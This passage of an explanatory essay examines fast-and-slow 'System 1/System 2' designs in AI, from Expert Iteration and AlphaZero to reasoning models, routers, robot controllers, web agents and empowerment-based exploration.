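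A model uses the same network to produce its first token and its thousandth. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a series of System-1-like steps that resembles System 2 because the model rereads what it has written, much as a person uses a notepad. This is close to Sotala's view of human deliberation. Hagendorff and colleagues' account supports a distinction between less and more computation, but it is also compatible with the view that there is only one process.

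Evidence about effort would be more convincing if models worked harder on the same things as people. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same word analogies and found that misleading similarities in meaning made both less accurate, and pushed people into reasoning step by step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 wrote longer chains of thought about sentences that people find hard to parse, but it also wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes 3,000, about simple sentences that people understand without effort. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports more generally that models reason too much about easy problems and too little about hard ones. People also sometimes fail to deliberate when they should, but they don't reason at length to understand a simple sentence.

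## Machines built with a fast part and a slow part

Psychologists' tests can show whether a finished model behaves as if it had two systems. Some engineers have deliberately built machines with two components, one that answers at once and another that works the problem out. Such a machine may do well for reasons unrelated to the split, such as a larger network or better training data. The most useful evidence comes from experiments in which the builders removed one component, or gave the other more computation, and measured how performance changed.

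### A search that trains a network

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, borrowed Kahneman's title for a method called Expert Iteration, which they tried on the board game Hex. The fast part is a neural network that looks at a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. The slow part is a tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game and counts how they end. The two parts improve each other in a loop:

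1. The network plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The search analyses each position, with the network's probabilities as a guide.
3. The network trains to predict what the search preferred.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

The search has to keep deciding which move to simulate next. It picks the one with the highest score, where

score = wins / *n* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*) + *w* × *p* / (*n* + 1)

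Here *N* is the number of simulations so far, *n* is the number that began with this move, *p* is the network's probability for the move, and *c* and *w* are constants. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the search gathers its own evidence.

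Suppose that *c* is 0.1, *w* is 2, and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has won 30 of 50, and the network gave it a probability of 0.1. Move B has won 2 of 5, but the network gave it 0.5. Without the network's term, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.50, so the search would stay with A. With the term, A still scores 0.63 but B scores 0.66, so the search tries B again. If B has won only 40 percent of its simulations by the time it has had 20, its score falls back to about 0.50 and the search returns to A.

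The network then learns from the counts. For each position, its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −Σ (*n* / *N*) × ln *p*

summed over the moves. If the search spent 70 percent of its simulations on one move and 30 percent on another, a network that rates them equally has a loss of 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which the network reaches when its probabilities are also 70 and 30 percent. A second loss trains the network to estimate the chance of winning, *v*, from the result of the game, *z*, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

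loss = −[*z* × ln *v* + (1 − *z*) × ln(1 − *v*)]

Anthony, Tian and Barber tested what each part adds. The search guided by the network beat the same search without it in 97 percent of games. Doubling the unguided search let it win only 56 percent of games against the original. So the fast part, the network, added something that more search couldn't easily replace. Training also went better with the search than with a standard method that teaches a network directly from wins and losses.

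### Slow work that becomes fast

More surprisingly, the network won 87 of 162 games, about half, when it played without any search against the search it had learned to copy. A single pass through the network now chose moves about as well as a long series of simulations.

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same kind of loop. The textbook *Learning to Play* calls it surprising that a single architecture could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its designers did not even build in the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for examining about 900 times fewer positions by concentrating on promising moves.

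The slow part still matters a great deal. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go, with and without its search. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program had 5,185. A lead of 400 points on the Elo scale means winning about ten games for every one lost.

These programs are the best case for a two-part design, because the parts do different things and each is much weaker without the other. They also make the two systems harder to tell apart, as practice did for Shiffrin and Schneider's participants, because the network can learn to judge in one pass what previously took a search.

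The programs also don't have to decide when to switch from fast to slow thinking. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) points out that the usual practice is to search for as long as the application allows. The search also needs a simulator. A chess program can compute exactly what position follows each move, but nobody has a comparable simulator for most of the questions people ask a language model.

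Copying the psychology more closely doesn't guarantee good results. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) presents a solver for coloured-grid puzzles that joins "System 1 intuitions" to "System 2 reasoning". It solved 10.8 percent of the training puzzles and 3.0 percent of the evaluation puzzles, while people solve about 85 percent. On a simpler one-dimensional version it scored 83.1 percent, better than GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost. Joffe and Eliasmith consider it the most cognitively plausible solver of its kind, but plausibility is a different aim from scoring well.

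### Learning to think before answering

Reasoning models have no separate search component. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a single network that writes a chain of thought and then an answer. As Hanna and Corrado describe its training, the developers added markers for the start and end of the thinking. An automatic checker, run on the final answer but not on the thinking, determined whether the model earned a reward for a correct answer. The model also earned a smaller reward for using the markers properly.

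The method behind this is model-free reinforcement learning, which Hanna and Corrado compare to System 1. So habit-like learning produced behaviour that resembles deliberation. Hanna and Corrado ask when such learning should lead to thinking, because a thought earns no reward and changes nothing outside the model.

Their answer begins with a proof that an agent following the best possible policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) never thinks. If later rewards count for less, an agent that knows the right action should take it at once, because thinking only delays the reward. Thinking helps an agent that doesn't yet know the right action but can reach a state where it acts better by thinking.

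Their example has ten positions in a row with a reward at the far right. The agent has two internal modes. In the first, it always walks left, away from the reward, and in the second it always walks right. Its only possible thought is to change modes. Each step multiplies the value of the reward by 0.9, so for an agent five steps from the goal,

walking left: 0
changing mode, then walking right: 0.9⁶ = 0.53
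walking right at once: 0.9⁵ = 0.59

After one round of training, the agent changes modes and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight there from nearby positions but still thinks first from distant ones. After ten rounds it never thinks, so here too the slow route is a step toward learning a fast one.

The result depends on the agent's initial abilities. If neither mode led to the goal, switching modes would gain nothing and training would never select it. This kind of thinking therefore gives access to abilities the agent already has. Hanna and Corrado argue that language models have such abilities because they have learned to continue many kinds of text, including worked solutions.

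They tested this by having 11 small open models add five four-digit numbers. The models got between 0 and 7 percent right without intermediate steps, and between 29 and 96 percent right with the steps in the prompt. However, the researchers wrote the correct partial sums themselves, so the models had only one addition left to do. The experiment shows how much good intermediate text helps, but it did not test whether a model would produce that text.

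A second experiment removes the parts one at a time. An agent on a five-by-five grid first learns two tasks, going to the bottom right corner and going to the top left. It then has to learn to do one after the other. It can also output the letters A and B, which have no effect on the grid but were paired with the two tasks in its early training.

| | Can output the letters | Can't output the letters |
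|---|---|---|
| Learned the errands first | Learned quickly | Learned, but much more slowly |
| Started from nothing | Never learned | Never learned |

The trained agent wrote A and went to the bottom right of the small grid, then wrote B and went to the top left. Earlier experience was essential, and thinking made learning faster. The agent that couldn't use the letters used ordinary moves in place of thoughts. Two or three moves down were enough to start its trip to the bottom corner.

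Under the theory, the agent should also keep thinking only as long as each further thought improves its next action enough to outweigh the delay. The same learned policy chooses between thinking and acting at every step, whereas in De Neys's account of people, a separate measure of uncertainty starts and ends deliberation. Perhaps real models keep thinking, unlike the agent in the example, because they never run out of unfamiliar questions. Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be especially useful to an agent too small to learn every task it will meet.

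### A router or one model with a dial

Developers still have to decide how much computation each question gets. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how hard the message looked and whether the user had asked for careful thought. Part of the router failed for some hours around the launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less clever.

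This invented example illustrates what a router has to achieve. Suppose 80 percent of questions are easy and the rest are hard. The fast model uses 1 unit of computation per question and gets 90 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones right. The slow model uses 20 units per question and gets 95 percent of easy questions and 80 percent of hard ones right.

| Arrangement | Correct | Average cost |
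|---|---|---|
| Fast model for everything | 78% | 1 |
| Slow model for everything | 92% | 20 |
| Slow model for a random fifth of questions | 81% | 4.8 |
| Slow model for exactly the hard questions | 88% | 4.8 |

Using two models blindly adds three points, and choosing well between them adds another seven without using more computation. If a company reports only the first and last rows, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the router, because the system in the last row also uses nearly five times as much computation as the fast model.

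The router has to judge a question before anyone has tried to answer it, which is often difficult. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, looks easier than it is. A single model that can vary its effort may start a short calculation, find an inconsistency and keep working. Anthropic argued for this design when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, comparing the model to a person, who uses one brain for both quick answers and reflection. Users could turn on longer thinking and limit its length. The comparison proves little, since dual-process theorists also think that people have one brain, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on it.

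Adjustable effort has since become common, and all six models that Halimeh and colleagues used as shoppers in 2026 had it. OpenAI said at the launch of GPT-5 that it intended to merge the fast and slow abilities into one model. Separate fast models still make sense for the narrow decisions Roitman has in mind, such as spotting spam.

### Working hard without writing it down

A language model can do more computation without writing any reasoning, so an answer without a chain of thought is not necessarily System 1.

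In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), Jang, Yang and Augenstein inserted meaningless characters, such as rows of full stops or spaces, between a multiple-choice question and the word "Answer:". The network processes every character it reads and can use the results when it predicts the answer, so the extra characters give it more room to compute, though they contain no reasoning. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and by much less in larger models.

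That figure is the best result from many combinations of character, quantity and model, so it overstates what one could expect from any particular choice. Placing the same characters after the word "Answer:" made performance much worse, since the model tended to predict another filler character. With more than 1,024 characters, accuracy almost always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. Still, the gains in small models are evidence that extra computation can help even when nobody can read it as a series of steps.

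Other networks plan internally. Hanna and Corrado cite a 2019 study by Guez and colleagues in which planning-like computation emerged in a network with no built-in planning component. In 2025 Bush and colleagues looked inside such a network and found that it proposed and evaluated sequences of future actions before choosing an action, although an observer who saw only the chosen action would have classed it as a reflex.

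The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that the strongest current models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. This is roughly what one would expect if pretraining, like AlphaZero's loop, moves work from the written steps into the network.

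It also separates two ideas that the table of System 2 properties combines. A process is deliberate if it compares options and works through intermediate results, and explicit if someone could read or report those results. A process can be deliberate without being explicit. Asking a model to answer at once removes only the explicit part, so when a 2026 model answers correctly this way, the experimenter can't conclude that the problem needed only a quick association.

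### Robots with two or three speeds

Hanna and Corrado's theory assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. A robot can't rely on that assumption, and robot makers have eagerly adopted the two-system labels.

In February 2025 the American company Figure announced Helix, a controller for its humanoid robots. A large network that Figure calls System 2 interprets the camera images and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes a summary to a much smaller network, System 1, which sets the robot's movements 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, released the following month, has the same arrangement. Its System 2 runs 10 times a second, and its System 1 produces movements 120 times a second.

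This design is mostly a response to how quickly objects move. A dropped cup falls nearly 8 centimetres in an eighth of a second, but only about a tenth of a millimetre in a two-hundredth of a second. If the large network can't run faster than eight times a second, something else has to make corrections between runs. A single network could output a batch of movements at a time, but it couldn't react to a slip until the batch was finished.

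The builders' results are less informative about the split itself. Figure showed two robots putting away groceries they had never handled before, which is impressive, but it didn't show how they performed with one part removed. NVIDIA reported that GR00T N1 completed more tasks than a well-known controller called Diffusion Policy. But Diffusion Policy had learned only from examples of the tested tasks, while GR00T N1 had also trained on a large collection of videos, simulations and other robots' movements, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of two speeds from the benefit of more training.

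In January 2026, Figure announced a later version of Helix that added a third network, called System 0, beneath the other two. It runs 1,000 times a second and handles whole-body balance and coordination. Dual-process theory doesn't predict a third level, but a robot that walks while carrying dishes needs one because balance requires faster corrections than grasping does.

The labels also mean something different in robots, where "System 2" is only the slowest of the networks. Helix's System 2 recognises objects in about an eighth of a second, which psychologists would consider a textbook case of System 1 in a person.

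### Choosing the effort for each action

A language-model agent that does research on the web can take dozens of steps, and reasoning at length before each one is slow. In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the two most common steps. In a search, the agent writes a query, and in a visit, it picks a page from the results and says what to extract. The agents wrote 1.65 to 2.95 times as many reasoning tokens before a search as before a visit.

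Zhong and colleagues then changed how the agent produced one kind of action and left the rest alone. They could use a large or a small model, and turn reasoning on or off. They tested two families of models, MiroThinker and Qwen3, on a benchmark of 103 research questions. Converted from percentages, the numbers of correct answers were:

| What they changed | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (large model, reasoning throughout) | 65 | 30 |
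| Searches by small model with reasoning | 65 | 30 |
| Searches by large model without reasoning | 59 | 24 |
| Searches by small model without reasoning | 57 | 23 |
| Visits by small model with reasoning | 58 | 23 |
| Visits by large model without reasoning | 66 | 29 |
| Visits by small model without reasoning | 56 | 25 |

A small model can handle searches if it can reason, while visits require a large model but no reasoning. With only 103 questions, a gap of six in any one comparison could be chance, but the pattern is the same in both families.

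Zhong and colleagues call searching System 2 and visiting System 1. The labels don't fit very well, because fast thinking is usually assumed to need fewer resources, but their System 1 is the bigger model, with up to nine times as many parameters as their System 2. These agents draw on two separate resources, model size and reasoning, and the best mixture differs from one action to the next.

To explain the pattern, they measured how uncertain the model was about each action, using the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. Without reasoning, the model was less certain about searches than about visits, and reasoning reduced its uncertainty about searches more. Uncertainty explains the pattern better than the labels do, because an engineer could measure it for a new kind of action and predict whether reasoning would help. But the measure can understate how uncertain an agent is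 about which page to visit, because the agent can copy the web address from the search results, which makes most of its tokens easy to predict.

The finished system prepares two candidates for each step, one by the small model with reasoning and one by the large model without. It usually takes the first for searches and the second for visits. It then asks the large model whether the proposed step makes progress, and accepts the step if

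ln(probability of "yes") − ln(probability of "no")

is above a threshold. Otherwise the large model reasons the step through from the start. Zhong and colleagues set the threshold so that this happens about 20 percent of the time. The system ran 1.33 to 3.28 times as fast as an agent that always reasons, with comparable accuracy.

They also compared the mixture with versions that used only one kind of draft and the same check. On the 103 questions, MiroThinker got 65 right with the mixture, 61 when the large model wrote every draft without reasoning, and 58 when the small model wrote every draft. On a second benchmark, the three versions were within one percentage point of each other. So most of the time saved comes from drafting quickly and checking the result, while mixing the two kinds of draft adds a few correct answers on some tasks. The result of the check determines when the system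 reasons at length. Evaluating a specific draft is easier than a router's task of evaluating a question before there is a draft.

### Rewarding exploration

All these designs control how much effort a machine puts into a given problem. Gopnik's work on children suggests that engineers could also ask how a machine should choose its problems. Liquin and Gopnik found that four-year-olds will try things they expect to go badly. A machine built only to earn points or get correct answers has little reason to do that.

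Engineers can add a reward for exploring. Novelty is the obvious thing to reward, but a machine rewarded for it may watch television static forever, because every frame is new even though none can teach it anything. Gopnik favours a reward called empowerment, which Daniel Polani and colleagues first proposed in 2005. In *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a Mindscape interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she explains it as a reward for actions that have predictable effects on the world, and for having as many such effects as possible.

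Formally, empowerment measures how much an agent's action tells an observer about the outcome:

empowerment = the largest possible value of *H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome, given the action)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and the agent may choose among its actions in any proportion. Eight equally likely outcomes make 3 bits of uncertainty, because 2³ = 8. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, illustrate the idea with light switches and dials, to which one can add figures:

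| Device | Uncertainty before the action | Uncertainty once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with two settings | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Dial with eight brightness levels | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits |
| Dial that picks one of eight levels at random | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Switch that does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for novelty would favour the random dial as much as the working one. Empowerment favours only the working dial.

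Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues argue that seeking empowerment amounts to learning causes. On one influential view in philosophy, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, and an empowered agent looks for this same relation. They cite experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon tied a baby's foot to a mobile. Three-month-old babies kicked to make it move, and in similar studies babies kept acting even once they only glanced at the result. In a more recent study, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which would make sense if they were testing the connection but not if they just wanted to see the mobile move.

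They also ran their own experiment with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. One machine always made stars of the same size. A second made large, medium or small stars depending on which slot people used. A third made stars of random sizes. When asked to make an extra-small star with new slots, 46 percent of the children and 81 percent of the adults chose the correct slot on the second machine. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults chose the second, which has the most empowerment.

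When people could keep a machine just to play with, 59 percent of the adults still chose the second one, but only 31 percent of the children did, about what we would expect if they had no preference. Gopnik told Carroll that children seem to like playing with a machine that is surprising in a systematic way. In this experiment, the children preferred control when they had a job to do but not when they were free to explore, which is when the theory most depends on that preference.

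In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, children, adults and trained agents played Crafter, a simplified Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. People who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had more varied experiences and more empowerment, a measure of their control over the game. The amount of new information they collected didn't predict their success. But the researchers calculated empowerment from what each player had already tried, and counted untried actions as offering almost no control. Players who got further in the game were therefore bound to have higher empowerment, so the correlation is little evidence of what motivated them.

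In that study, agents given a reward designed for the game did better on most measures than agents rewarded for exploring in general. None of the agents trained on empowerment itself, which is hard to compute in a large environment.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) approximate empowerment by training one policy to carry out many skills that an observer could tell apart by their results. The more of these skills work from a given situation, the more empowerment the situation has. A second policy learns to reach situations where many skills work. After a billion steps in Crafter, their agents unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements in a typical game, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents with general exploration rewards. The new agents gathered wood, made tools, built shelters against the monsters and avoided being killed, without being directly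 rewarded for any of this. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

The researchers had to choose which outcomes counted. In Crafter, they counted only changes to the agent's inventory, because otherwise it might have learned to control its hunger by starving. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball walked to the middle and ignored the ball when every feature of the scene counted, but went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions when only the ball's position counted. Children have no experimenter to choose which outcomes count for them, so empowerment leaves part of their exploration unexplained.

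The two parts of Ji and colleagues' agent differ in role rather than speed. One gathers possibilities and the other uses them, which is closer to the explore-exploit trade-off than to System 1 and System 2. To test whether the parts depend on each other, Ji and colleagues trained them separately instead of having the first hand over to the second during each game. The skills still worked from the starting position, but the agent no longer reliably reached the places where it could do the most.
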